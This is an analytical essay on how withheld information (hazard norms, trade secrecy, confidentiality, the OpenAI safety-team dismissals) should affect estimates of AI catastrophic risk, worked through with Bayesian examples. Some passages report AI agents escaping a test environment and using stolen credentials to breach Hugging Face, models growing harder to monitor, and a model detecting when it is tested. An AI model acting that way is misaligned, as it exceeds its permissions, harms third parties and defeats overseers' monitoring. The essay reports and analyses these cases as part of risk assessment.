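# Inferring the strength of the AI risk case from what goes unpublished

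## What is kept out of the public case on AI risk, and why

The debate over catastrophic AI risk is about whether advanced AI systems could cause harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity, for instance by escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. Much of this debate is public, but researchers, companies and governments withhold part of it, for reasons that range from fear of helping attackers to ordinary business secrecy. An outsider judging the risk therefore has to ask whether the published and unpublished reasons together would justify a higher probability of catastrophe than the published ones alone.

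The published case means the arguments and evidence, for and against, that anyone can read. It covers how quickly AI systems are gaining abilities, how hard they are to control, test results such as measurements of how well a model can hack, and the judgements of experts, some of whom run AI companies. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues set out the usual argument about control in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*: developers train systems by trial and error, rewarding behaviour that looks desirable, without learning in detail what objective the system has ended up with. People also struggle to give accurate feedback on tasks they cannot do themselves, and some dangers may only appear once a system is capable enough to deceive. Among the experts, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Critics reply that trends in ability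 can flatten, that ordinary engineering may solve the control problem, that contrived tests reveal little about normal use, and that experts disagree widely while the companies some of them run profit from talk of powerful products.

### A censored sample

Suppose a traveller reads the guest book of a small hotel. A hundred guests each wrote on one page, and forty pages are missing. If they were lost to a coffee spill, the remaining sixty are still a fair guide to what guests thought. If the owner tore out the complaints, the traveller should think worse of the hotel than the remaining pages suggest. The owner might instead have removed every page on which a guest had left a home address. That rule also depends on what guests wrote, but it doesn't obviously favour praise or complaints. It would mislead the traveller only if guests who left addresses were, say, unusually happy.

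A censored sample is one from which some items are missing because of what they say, rather than by accident. The published case on AI risk is a censored sample, from which several parties withhold material under different rules. A filter is any rule, incentive or pressure that decides which reasons get published. A withheld reason is an argument or piece of evidence that its holder has chosen, or has had, to keep unpublished. Six filters account for most of what is missing: rules about dangerous information, commercial secrecy, employment and confidentiality terms, the fear of looking alarmist or feeding hype, government classification, and some people having nothing worth publishing.

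The more a missing item would have changed a reader's belief, the more its absence matters. That change is easiest to calculate with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The updated odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

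In an invented example, a reader puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1:9. A test result then appears that is three times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, which raises the odds to 3:9, a probability of 25%. A second, independent result is three times as probable in the safe world, so its likelihood ratio is 1/3 and the reader returns to 10%. If only the alarming result had been published, the reader would have stayed at 25%, and if only the reassuring one had been, the reader would have ended at odds of 1:27, or about 3.6%. That difference comes entirely from the decision about what to publish.

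### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard in 2011 as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Instructions for a thermonuclear weapon are a standard example. AI researchers sometimes use a narrower term, "exfohazard". *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines it as information that is safe for an individual to know but becomes dangerous if widely known. The post's chief example is AI capability insights, which are findings that help someone build more powerful AI.

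An argument that AI is dangerous can itself be dangerous to publish if it explains how to make AI more capable. Someone who believes that AI will soon match human researchers has to explain why. If they only point to the upward trend, a doubter can reply that the trend will stop. A more specific answer is more persuasive. It might say that today's systems lack a particular component, that the component looks easy to add, and that a small experiment suggests it works. But an engineer can use the same details to decide what to build next, so a careful person will publish the vague argument and withhold the specific one.

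In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide a training budget between the size of a language model and the amount of text it learns from. Forecasters can use the laws as evidence about how fast performance will rise with spending, but developers can also use them to train better models on the same budget. Wasil and colleagues think the paper may have increased the number of groups able to develop powerful language models.

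Sceptics face the same difficulty, though people often overlook this. The argument that AI systems will not get far until someone gives them a durable memory is reassuring, but a rival developer could also use it to decide what to build. A rule against publishing capability insights will therefore keep out some good arguments that powerful AI is far away, along with good arguments that it is near.

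AI companies have held back some of their own research for some years. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it rarely publishes capability work because it does not want to speed up AI progress. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, suggested around the same time that the field's open publishing may need to end. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, had by then made non-disclosure the default for its new research. Wasil and colleagues, who report the first two statements, give two reasons for leaning towards non-disclosure. A group can still publish withheld work later, but it cannot take back what it has published. Indiscriminate sharing also gives the most help to the least cautious developers, who may be the most likely to scale up and deploy powerful models. They accept that withholding work prevents outside safety researchers from finding flaws in it.

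The LessWrong post extends the norm to people who do not believe in the hazard. Under the proposed policy, a researcher who is told a claim in confidence and finds it preposterous still keeps it private, and does not even publish a refutation, unless they already knew of the claim or later reach it independently. The argument is that nobody knows whose view of AI risk is correct, so if each researcher leaks whatever looks harmless on their own view, either dangerous ideas will leak too or people will stop talking to anyone outside their own circle. A commenter objected that the policy seemed to let any worried third party veto a discussion. The author replied that only the worries of the person who passed on the claim count. Even in that milder form, the policy keeps rebuttals out of print along with the claims they rebut, so outsiders see neither.

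Biosecurity, the field that works to prevent natural and deliberate epidemics, has had similar norms for longer and has written some of them down. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, advise newcomers not to brainstorm new ways of causing harm, to stick to well-known historical examples, and to consult others before acting alone. They point out that even if twenty-four people think of a dangerous idea and keep quiet, a twenty-fifth can release it irreversibly. A warning can be hazardous even without technical detail. In a 1999 email they cite, Ayman al-Zawahiri told an associate that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept voicing concern about how simple the weapons were to produce.

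Bakerlee and Alexanian also give a hypothetical calculation, in which a new weapon design accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years and will become widely known in ten years if nobody discloses it sooner. The world would then be exposed for 20 of the 30 years. Publishing the design today would expose the world for all 30, raising the design's contribution by half, from 5 to 7.5. They call this an extra 2.5 percentage points of risk, which is right only if the 5% is a probability of catastrophe. But they introduce it as a share of the total risk, and on that reading the total grows by a fortieth. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from publishing, which they discuss separately and expect to be small in many cases, because programmers can usually patch a software flaw, while a biological weakness is often much harder to fix.

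Their list of topics that seem safe to discuss shows how such a norm shapes public debate. It includes a hypothetical respiratory virus with a 99% fatality rate and the contagiousness of measles, as long as nobody speculates about the biology. It also includes the current ability of language models to provide information on classic agents such as anthrax. But they class the models' ability to come up with ideas for novel weapons as a possible hazard. A reader who wants to know what AI adds to the biological threat would surely ask about novel weapons first, and people who follow the guidance will not discuss the answer in public. If they follow it well, the published case will consist largely of old examples and abstract scenarios, however much or little they know.

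Practitioners disagree about whether this caution is wise. *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, contains eleven replies from biosecurity experts and shows very little consensus. One recalled that in the early 1940s the mere fact that an atomic bomb was possible was among the most closely guarded secrets, and thinks the same can be true in biology. Another said, in effect, that adversaries able to exploit a theoretical possibility have probably read the literature already, and that those who haven't would struggle to use it. A third had found it surprisingly hard even to define the problem when starting in the field, because people would not articulate it, and blamed secrecy for doubts about whether the worry was justified. Another expert, who receives confidential material and is generally unimpressed by it, suspects that other people's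 threat models contain severe mistakes but cannot find them because nobody shares enough to check.

### The other filters, and which way each one leans

Commercial secrecy often covers the same findings as the information hazard filter, but for a different reason. A better training method is worth money for as long as rivals lack it. Outsiders can rarely tell the two motives apart, and a company can honestly cite both. These secrets may bear on safety. Forlini (2026) recounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that in September 2026 the news site The Information published concerns about whether people can still monitor Astra, OpenAI's latest model. The Information drew on a leak about a supposed new design. If the leak was accurate, a design choice that affects human oversight was a trade secret until someone leaked it.

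Confidentiality terms bind people, who may know things that no document records. The most prominent recent example is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which became public on 1 October 2026. The two sides' accounts should be discussed separately.

Fear for one's reputation is harder to document, because people who stay quiet to protect their standing seldom say so. One of the biosecurity experts told 80,000 Hours that people who discuss outlandish-sounding scenarios without some skill can lose credibility that is hard to regain. There is no reason to think AI researchers are immune. The fear of feeding hype is better documented. Wasil and colleagues recommend restrictive publication policies partly because excitement about AI draws in competitors and pushes everyone to cut corners. They note that the release of ChatGPT appears to have added to acceleration and hype, and that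 the release of Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, raised awareness of the dangers. A vivid demonstration of a worrying ability both feeds hype and raises awareness, which gives a cautious laboratory a reason to keep it private.

Government classification is backed by law. A biosecurity expert in government told 80,000 Hours that contractors who think of a new vulnerability while working on a government contract have to classify it, even if the idea is their own. The nearest documented parallel in AI is companies' promises to report some risks to governments. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) records that Anthropic promised to notify a relevant US government body if a model needs stronger protections than the second level of its safety scale, and that Google DeepMind "aims to share information" with authorities if a model reaches a critical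 capability level and poses an unmitigated material risk. Neither promise amounts to classification, but findings reported this way may reach officials without being made public.

Some people who hint at private reasons have no good ones. The LessWrong post acknowledges that a claim shared in confidence may strike the listener as obviously wrong, irrelevant, trivial or vacuous. The unimpressed biosecurity expert has had that experience repeatedly. Results can also go unpublished because they are dull, as when a team looks for a dangerous ability, finds none, and sees no point in writing it up.

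The six filters do not all bias the public case in the same direction. The last column below is a judgement about each filter's tendency, and a particular withheld reason can go against it.

| Filter | AI example | Reasons it tends to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Information hazard rules | Anthropic rarely publishes capability work, as Wasil and colleagues report | Both. Specific arguments that powerful AI is near, and attack routes, raise the estimate; rebuttals and accounts of what current systems lack lower it |
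| Commercial secrecy | The design behind the Astra monitoring concerns that Forlini describes | Both, with a lean towards reasons that raise the estimate, since a firm gains customers by publishing good news about safety. Safeguards that rivals could copy are an exception |
| Employment and confidentiality terms | OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers | Mostly reasons that raise the estimate: staff with reassuring news have less to fear from sharing it |
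| Fear of looking alarmist or of feeding hype | The advice of Wasil and colleagues to limit hype through publication policy | Mostly reasons that raise the estimate. In a group where alarm is the normal view, doubt may be the embarrassing thing to voice |
| Government classification | Company promises to notify governments, which the Future of Life Institute lists | Mostly reasons that raise the estimate, because dangerous findings trigger the notice. An official finding that a threat is overblown could stay secret as well |
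| Nothing worth publishing | Confided claims that listeners find trivial or wrong | Neither, where there is no reason to remove. Unwritten null results would lower the estimate |

### What companies can do with evidence about risk

Much of the evidence on the most capable systems comes from the companies that build them. These companies decide which tests to run and which results to release, so evidence can be missing from the published case because no one ran the test, as well as because a company withheld the result. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) argues that AI firms may have incentives to preclude, conceal or distort information about risk. It uses the record of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to sort the methods into four groups. A firm can influence what research happens and how (information generation).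 It can control who sees the results, inside and outside the company (visibility). It can shape how people interpret the evidence and how far they trust it (perceived credibility). And it can avoid or limit its own recognition that a risk exists (acknowledgment).

An incident from the summer of 2026 illustrates the first two groups, though Ezell and Bucknall did not apply them to it. In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own over long periods, had got out of their test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, for information they needed for a task. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a letter that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives later sent to Altman. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that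 two employees had warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This is a matter of information generation, because nobody recorded what better monitoring would have caught, so no whistleblower could leak it later. The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter, which is a matter of visibility.

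Ezell and Bucknall do not establish how common such conduct is among AI firms. They reason from incentives and from the history of other industries, and a company can have an incentive to hide something without acting on it. AI firms also differ from tobacco firms in having commercial reasons to publish. Wasil and colleagues point out that research findings attract investors and talented staff. Firms may therefore readily publish impressive results about what a model can do, even when those results support the case for danger, but results about weak oversight offer them no such reward. Ezell and Bucknall propose having outsiders carry out risk assessments, limiting confidentiality protections, protecting people who report risks, changing liability and immunity rules, expanding legal privileges, and improving scientific oversight. They would also make some experiments mandatory, which most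 directly addresses the problem of tests that never happen.

### The OpenAI dismissals

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR and the research group Redwood Research to examine its internal records. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

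OpenAI said that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported OpenAI's further claims that each had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An OpenAI research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns, and strongly agreed with the three researchers' safety recommendations. Forlini noted that OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations. Later reporting in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) indicated that OpenAI may have suspected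 leaks of model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. It placed the dismissals after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The suspected leaks and the arrest gave OpenAI reason to worry about its secrets, whatever it thought of its safety staff.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the stated reason was that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he called it a pretext. For Wang, the company cited her access to an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote that Wang had been given that access for recruiting, had asked the IT department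 to remove it, and had reported it within minutes when she accidentally opened a sensitive message. They also wrote that Balesni carefully removed sensitive details from what he shared, and that the company was still making up its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work went on.

Given that last detail, both accounts could be partly true. When rules are new and changing, a person can break one in good faith. An outsider cannot settle the question without the specifics, and METR, which might know some of them, declined to comment.

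For the published case, though, the company's motive matters less than what the remaining staff believe it was. Korbak and colleagues wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and that if normal conduct last month is grounds for dismissal this month, everyone has to guess where the line is. This is plausible, because an unexplained firing gives cautious people a reason to avoid anything near the suspected offence, which here was contact with outside evaluators, one of the few routes by which evidence about unreleased systems reaches the public. Still, the claim that staff have gone quiet comes from three people with a stake in the dispute who no longer work there. OpenAI staff did speak up before the dismissals. By the letter's count, 394 of them had signed a petition over the summer in favour of "pacing", that is, slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety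 work can catch up. The firings also drew a good deal of attention, including from lawmakers, who asked Altman in the letter that Constantin covered to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to say whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns.

The researchers' letter is a small part of the censored sample. In it, they say the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, meaning that people are losing the ability to see what the models are doing. They do not give the cause, though Korbak had worked on finding it in models of the Astra class.

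## How far a withheld reason should move a belief

Readers of the three researchers' letter learn that evidence of a monitoring problem probably exists, without learning what it is. People often act on such news. In *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, Tal and Comesaña imagine a news item reporting that cancer researchers have found strong evidence linking the disease to frequent phone use. People who read it should become more confident that the link is real, even though they haven't seen the data and perhaps couldn't interpret them. If all the researchers on a question announced excellent evidence for a claim and then died before explaining it, the announcement would still count in the claim's favour, even though nobody could produce the evidence.

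It is hard to say how much a withheld reason should move a belief. That depends largely on how often people say they are withholding a reason when they have none.

### Evidence that evidence exists

In 2007 the philosopher Richard Feldman proposed the slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence", meaning that evidence that there is evidence for a claim also supports the claim. Eder and Brössel, in *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence*, repeat his example of two detectives working on the same crime, one with evidence against Lefty and the other with evidence against Righty. When each learns that the other has an equally good case, both should suspend judgement, even though neither has seen the other's evidence.

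The slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence" is false as a general rule. In *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, Fitelson (2011) counts anything that raises a claim's probability as evidence for it, and gives a counterexample. John sees a card drawn at random from a normal deck, and a second person learns only that the card is black. For the second person, the chance that it is the ace of spades doubles, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26. The chance that John knows it is the ace of spades also doubles, and that knowledge would prove that the card is an ace. But the chance that the card is an ace stays at 1 in 13, because half the aces are black and so is half the deck.

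Fitelson also has a counterexample to the idea that the news and the hidden evidence must support the claim when taken together. Suppose that John knows how old Joe is. On learning that Joe has a full head of white hair, an observer should think it more likely that John knows Joe to be over 35. Being over 35 makes baldness more likely, but a man with a full head of hair is not bald, whatever his age.

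Tal and Comesaña think that the card case does not count against the most plausible reading of the slogan. Learning that the card is black makes it more likely that John knows it is the ace of spades, but it also rules out the red aces. The chance that John has seen an ace of any suit therefore stays the same, at 4 in 52 before and 2 in 26 after. This is the reading that matters for people who hear "we have reasons we cannot share", because they are told that some reason exists but not which one.

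Roche (2014), in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, had already described a version of the card case that this reasoning does not cover, in which John sees the card only if it is the ace of spades. Learning that the card is black now doubles the chance that John has proof of an ace, but the chance of an ace still does not change. Tal and Comesaña answer that a belief should change on news that evidence exists at all, rather than on news that a certain person has it. The difference matters in practice for AI, because a company that hires twenty more safety testers becomes more likely to have proof of a dangerous flaw, but the hiring does not make the flaw more likely to exist.

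Even on this reading there are exceptions, such as the statement that there is evidence of rain in some place a million years ago but that it did not rain. Tal and Comesaña add the condition that the news must not cancel the support the evidence would give. McCutcheon's *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña* gives a counterexample to the amended principle. Roche's condition, called screening off, is safer, though Tal and Comesaña show that it is stricter than it needs to be. It requires that once we know whether the hidden evidence exists, the news about it does not count against the claim. A hint from an AI company could fail this test. If the company lets engineers mention a serious flaw only after their colleagues have fixed it, a mention is evidence both that there was a flaw and that the danger has passed.

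So the slogan works as a default, but a reader has to check for exceptions, and it leaves open how far to move a belief. Eder and Brössel give an exact answer for one kind of case. If another person has all of a reader's evidence and more, all of it true, and reasons from evidence in the same way, the reader should adopt that person's probability. The condition about reasoning matters in practice. Patients usually know more than their doctors about where an ankle hurts and how it bent, but doctors ask for that evidence and do the reasoning themselves rather than defer to their patients' diagnoses. A reader can't do that when the reason is withheld, and so has to trust the holder's judgement as well as the holder's honesty.

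More often, each side knows something that the other does not. Eder and Brössel show that the support from the combined evidence is then the sum of the support from the reader's evidence, the support from the other person's evidence, and a term for how well the two fit together. The last term can be large. For example, a reader may feel reassured because a model behaved well in published safety tests, while an insider knows that the model can detect when it is being tested. Taken alone, the insider's fact is only weak evidence about whether the model is dangerous, but combined with the test results, it removes most of the reassurance. Neither person could work out the size of that effect without knowing what the other knows.

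### Marbles in a jar

Unpossessed evidence is evidence that exists but that the person making the judgement has not seen. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne argued in 2015 that being aware of such evidence can undermine a belief, for instance when someone has reason to think they have missed evidence against that belief. He also argued that people should lose confidence when they have reason to doubt that their evidence is a fair sample of the whole.

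There has to be some limit to how far unseen evidence moves a belief, because almost everyone lacks almost all of the evidence on almost everything. Most people have read none of the research showing that the Earth orbits the Sun, and they are right not to worry about that. A random sample of arguments isn't quite the ideal either, since a newcomer to a debate does better with the best article from each side than with two picked at random. The useful test is whether the evidence and arguments someone has seen support roughly the same conclusion as the full set would.

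Other philosophers doubt that unseen evidence can make a belief unjustified. In *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, Goldberg objects to how some epistemologists use a set of thought experiments by Gilbert Harman. On Goldberg's reading, Harman's cases show that evidence a person doesn't possess can stop a belief from counting as knowledge, but Harman would have rejected the stronger thesis that it can make the belief unjustified. That dispute includes evidence the believer has no idea exists. A reader who has heard an insider hint at private reasons is better placed, because the reader can weigh the hint itself.

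Hrishikesh Joshi's *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure* (2022) uses Ballantyne's analysis to argue that pressure not to share evidence against a claim is a reason to be less confident in it. Joshi adapts Ballantyne's example of an opaque jar of 100 red and blue marbles. Someone shakes the jar, takes ten marbles from the top, and gets eight blue and two red. They can reasonably conclude that most of the marbles are blue, since a fair draw from an evenly split jar would produce eight or more blue marbles only about one time in twenty. The ninety unseen marbles are not much of a worry, because a marble's colour did not affect its chance of being near the top.

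Suppose we then learn that the red marbles are heavier, and that heavy marbles tend to sink when someone shakes the jar. The same draw is now much weaker evidence for a blue majority. If a red marble is only a quarter as likely as a blue one to end up near the top, an evenly split jar would typically yield about eight blue marbles and two red, which matches the draw. If the red marbles were heavier still, the same draw would suggest that most of the jar is red. In Joshi's analogy, the extra weight is the pressure not to share evidence for one side. People aren't naturally good at this adjustment, and in experiments they often reason as if missing data did not exist.

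Joshi adds an important qualification. Suppose that the red marbles are heavier because they contain iron filings, and that a magnet above the jar pulls them upwards. The two forces might cancel out, in which case the original conclusion stands, or the magnet might be stronger, leaving too many red marbles at the top. The filters on the published case for AI risk also bias it in different directions. Joshi insists that uncertainty about the balance is itself a reason for lower confidence. That seems right as long as lower confidence means a wider range of plausible answers. A reader who does not know which force is stronger has no reason to shift an estimate of 20% upwards rather than downwards, but does have a reason to hold it less firmly.

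### Three engineers and a dam

The jar example leaves out that the people who withhold evidence also have to form beliefs. In Joshi's other example, three engineers look after a dam that has brought power and irrigation to its region. Local politicians have staked their reputations on the dam, so nobody wants to hear doubts about it. All three engineers know that the builders used proper materials and that the structural engineering is sound. Each also knows one worrying fact that the others don't. One knows that rainfall has been unusually high, another that the spillway has design defects, and the third that the outlet pipe has been poorly maintained.

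Joshi gives all five facts equal weight. Each engineer therefore has two reasons to think that the dam will hold and one to think that it will break, and can sensibly conclude that it will hold. Together they have two reasons to think that it will hold and three to think that it will break. If the odds start out even and each fact doubles them one way or the other, each engineer will put the chance of a break at one in three, while the pooled facts put it at two in three. Joshi notes from the psychology literature that groups tend to discuss what every member already knows, and pressure to stay quiet makes this worse.

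Each engineer knows of a worry they haven't mentioned and knows why they haven't mentioned it, so each has grounds to suspect that the others are doing the same. An engineer might have the only piece of bad news, but can't be sure of that, and so should be less confident in the dam than their own three facts would suggest. An employee of an AI company who is withholding one awkward result can reason the same way.

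Pressure can also prevent evidence from being produced. Joshi cites John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1859 that people could not be as sure of Newton's physics if nobody had been allowed to question it. The evidence against Newton came later, from Einstein and subsequent experiments, so nobody was withholding it in 1859. But a strong enough stigma would have discouraged people from looking for it.

Because people fall for misleading claims, a community that discourages them may end up with a better sample of claims than one that lets everything through. Joshi accepts that social pressure sometimes has this effect, but denies that anyone should count on it. Which opinions become costly to voice depends on things like how loud each faction is, how well it coordinates, and which side the mass media take, and these have little to do with who is right. He borrows a comparison with a sailor who sets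 out for Bermuda, lets the wind take the boat wherever it blows, and eventually reaches land. The sailor may have reached Bermuda, but would be foolish to bet on it.

Joshi also thinks that people are better at judging a piece of evidence in front of them than at predicting which pressures will help people reach the truth in the long run. Suppose Carol is sure a claim is false and stops Benazir from presenting evidence for it to Arturo, who has no opinion. Even if Carol has reasoned perfectly, Benazir's evidence might fit together with something that only Arturo knows. Joshi makes an exception for real experts who warn the public about misleading evidence, such as a small study that appears to link a vaccine to autism. But the exception holds only if the experts themselves have a fair sample of the evidence, and expertise doesn't guarantee that, since the three engineers were experts too.

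The reply works well against social stigma. Its implications for the rules AI researchers follow about dangerous information are less clear, because those rules do not aim to remove falsehoods. Joshi's later paper, *The Censor's Burden*, separates people who suppress a claim because they think it would mislead from people who suppress it because they think it would do harm, whether or not it is true. A researcher who keeps quiet about a way to make models more capable belongs to the second group and, if anything, worries more about the idea if it works. The material withheld under information hazard rules could therefore be of better quality than what gets published, although outsiders cannot check, and a researcher can sincerely overrate an idea that no critic has examined.

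### The rule behind what gets shown

In both of Joshi's examples, the right conclusion depends on how the evidence reached the observer as well as on the evidence itself. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, makes the point with the Monty Hall problem. A game show contestant knows that one of three doors has money behind it and the other two have nothing. The contestant picks door 1. The host opens door 2, which has nothing behind it, and offers the chance to switch to door 3.

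Suppose money is behind one of three doors, a contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2, which is empty. Whether the contestant should switch to door 3 depends on the host's rule for opening doors. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, switching wins two times out of three, because the first pick is wrong that often and the money is then behind the remaining door. If the host always opens door 2 regardless of what is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the money. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already found the money, switching always loses.

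Yudkowsky's other example has a coin that is biased either two to one towards heads or two to one towards tails, with both equally likely at the start. Yudkowsky flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. He remarks that the probability of a heads bias could now be almost anything. The numbers bear him out:

| How the speaker chose what to report | Probability that the coin favours heads |
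|---|---|
| Picked those three flips in advance and would have reported them either way | 89% |
| Reports three heads, chosen at random, whenever there are at least three | 59% |
| Reports every head and leaves out every tail | 6% |

Under the first rule, each of the three heads is evidence for a heads bias with a likelihood ratio of 2, so together they give odds of 8 to 1. Under the second, the report shows only that at least three of the ten flips were heads, which would usually happen with either coin. Under the last, the seven flips the speaker left out must have been tails, so the odds are 16 to 1 against a heads bias.

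Filtered evidence still has some value. Yudkowsky warns against using the filter as an excuse to dismiss any argument one dislikes. Someone who already knows the best arguments for their own side can't cancel a new opposing argument by supposing that there must be unknown ones in their favour. An AI company's bad news about its own model remains bad news even if the company had reasons for releasing it.

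Why a speaker stops also matters. In the comments on his essay, Yudkowsky considers a clever advocate who argues, using only true statements, that a certain box contains a diamond. The listener's confidence should rise as the points accumulate, then drop sharply when the advocate says "therefore", because the listener now knows there are no more points to come. Another commenter imagines lightning killing the advocate just after the opening sentence. The listener learns nothing from the interruption about how many points were left, so should stay at about even odds. A researcher who breaks off because of a confidentiality agreement is more like the advocate struck by lightning, provided the agreement would have applied whatever came next.

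### A hint, with numbers

A reader should treat the sentence "we have reasons we cannot share" like the host's open door, and ask how likely someone would be to say it if the risk were high and how likely if the risk were low. The figures below are invented, but they show what the answer depends on.

Suppose the published case supports a 20% probability that the risk of catastrophe is high. If the risk is high, there is a 50% chance that insiders have a strong hidden argument for thinking so. If the risk is low, the chance is 20%, because clever people sometimes find impressive arguments for false claims. Insiders who have such an argument say "we have reasons we cannot share" 90% of the time. Insiders who have none say it with probability b, perhaps because they want to seem well informed or mistake a weak argument for a strong one.

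In 1,000 equally likely hypothetical situations, the risk is high in 200 and low in 800. A hidden argument exists in 100 of the high-risk situations and 160 of the low-risk ones, and its holders give the hint in 90 and 144 of these, respectively. Insiders give the hint at rate b in the other 100 high-risk and 640 low-risk situations, where there is no hidden argument.

| b | Hints when the risk is high | Hints when the risk is low | Probability of high risk after a hint |
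|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90 + 5 = 95 | 144 + 32 = 176 | 95 of 271, or 35% |
| 0.5 | 90 + 50 = 140 | 144 + 320 = 464 | 140 of 604, or 23% |
| 0.9 | 90 + 90 = 180 | 144 + 576 = 720 | 180 of 900, or 20% |

The likelihood ratio of the hint is (0.45 + 0.5b) / (0.18 + 0.8b), which falls from about 2.16 when b is 0.05 to 1 when b is 0.9.

How far the belief should move depends almost entirely on the gap between b and 0.9. If people with no secret say the sentence as often as people with one, a listener learns nothing from hearing it. The holders of the argument are as honest in the bottom row as in the top one, and their argument is as good, but their hint is worthless because other people say the same thing without having an argument. They can't make the hint informative again without revealing something.

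Even if b were zero, so that a hint proved that the argument exists, the probability would rise only to 38%, because the argument also exists in some low-risk situations. If persuasive arguments for high risk were nearly as common when the risk is low as when it is high, existing 40% of the time instead of 20%, the hint would take the reader only from 20% to 23%, even with b at 0.05. This is why someone who holds the argument cannot pass on their own sense of its strength by hinting at it. Joshi makes a related point about social pressure, that a sign of contrary evidence need not move anyone as far as the evidence itself would.

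A reader will usually be unsure about b. Suppose that an unfamiliar insider is equally likely to be careful (b = 0.05) or careless, hinting whether or not there is anything to hint at (b = 0.9). A hint should then move the reader's belief to between 23% and 24%. This is lower than about 27%, the simple average of the 35% for a careful insider and the 20% for a careless one. Careless people give far more hints, so any particular hint probably came from one of them.

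A reader can learn something about b from experience. The biosecurity expert who told 80,000 Hours that confidential material was generally unimpressive was in effect reporting a high b. Incentives also matter, since a speaker is less likely to hint for no reason if it could lose them a job or a friendship, and more likely if it gains them attention or funding. Partly for this reason, people were suspicious of those who claimed in 2019 to have secret reasons for expecting powerful AI soon.

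The calculation also depends on the listener knowing whether the hidden argument supports a higher or lower estimate of the risk. The same arithmetic applies when an insider says that private results make the danger look smaller. If a strong argument of that kind exists 50% of the time when the risk is low and 20% of the time when it is high, then a hint with b at 0.05 lowers the listener's probability that the risk is high from 20% to about 10%. If someone whose views are unknown says only that private reasons exist, the listener may not be justified in moving in either direction.

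### Counting a reason once

Suppose three employees of the same laboratory each say they have reasons they cannot share. With b at 0.05, a reader who treats these statements as independent evidence will multiply the odds by 2.16 three times and arrive at 72%. But if all three have the same argument in mind, the second and third statements only confirm that it exists. The correct figure is then 38%, which is the ceiling again, and more people hinting at the same argument cannot raise it any higher.

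Expert opinion produces a less obvious kind of double counting. The published case includes the judgements of experts, some of whom know things they can't publish. Their private reasons have already shaped the probabilities they state in public. Suppose a reader thinks the public arguments alone support 10%, but has moved to 20% because a well-informed researcher says 20%. The researcher then mentions that the estimate rests partly on confidential results. If the reader now applies the calculation above and moves to 35%, the reader will be more alarmed than the person who has seen the results. Under Eder and Brössel's rule for someone who knows more than the reader and reasons the same way, the reader should have stayed at 20%.

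Eder and Brössel give an everyday example of this. A host who is wondering whether Ben will come to a party learns that Ann has evidence that he will. If Ann's evidence is exactly the evidence the host already has, the host's belief should not change. The same is true in the AI case, though the overlap is harder to see because the reader has the expert's conclusion but not the expert's reasons.

The hint does count if the reader's 20% came from the arguments alone, ignoring what insiders think. Most people will have given expert opinion some weight without keeping track of how much, so they should move by less than the full amount. Learning about a private source can even reduce the weight that expert opinion deserves. If ten researchers in a survey formed their views after the same confidential briefing, their ten estimates are closer to one observation than to ten.

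If the hidden argument later becomes public, a reader who went from 20% to 35% on the strength of a hint should go back to 20% and judge the argument from there. If the argument is three times as probable in a high-risk world as in a low-risk one, the new estimate is 43%. Starting from 35% would give 62%, but only because the reader would be counting the argument twice, first from the hint and then from reading it.

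## Whether the hidden part makes the case stronger or weaker

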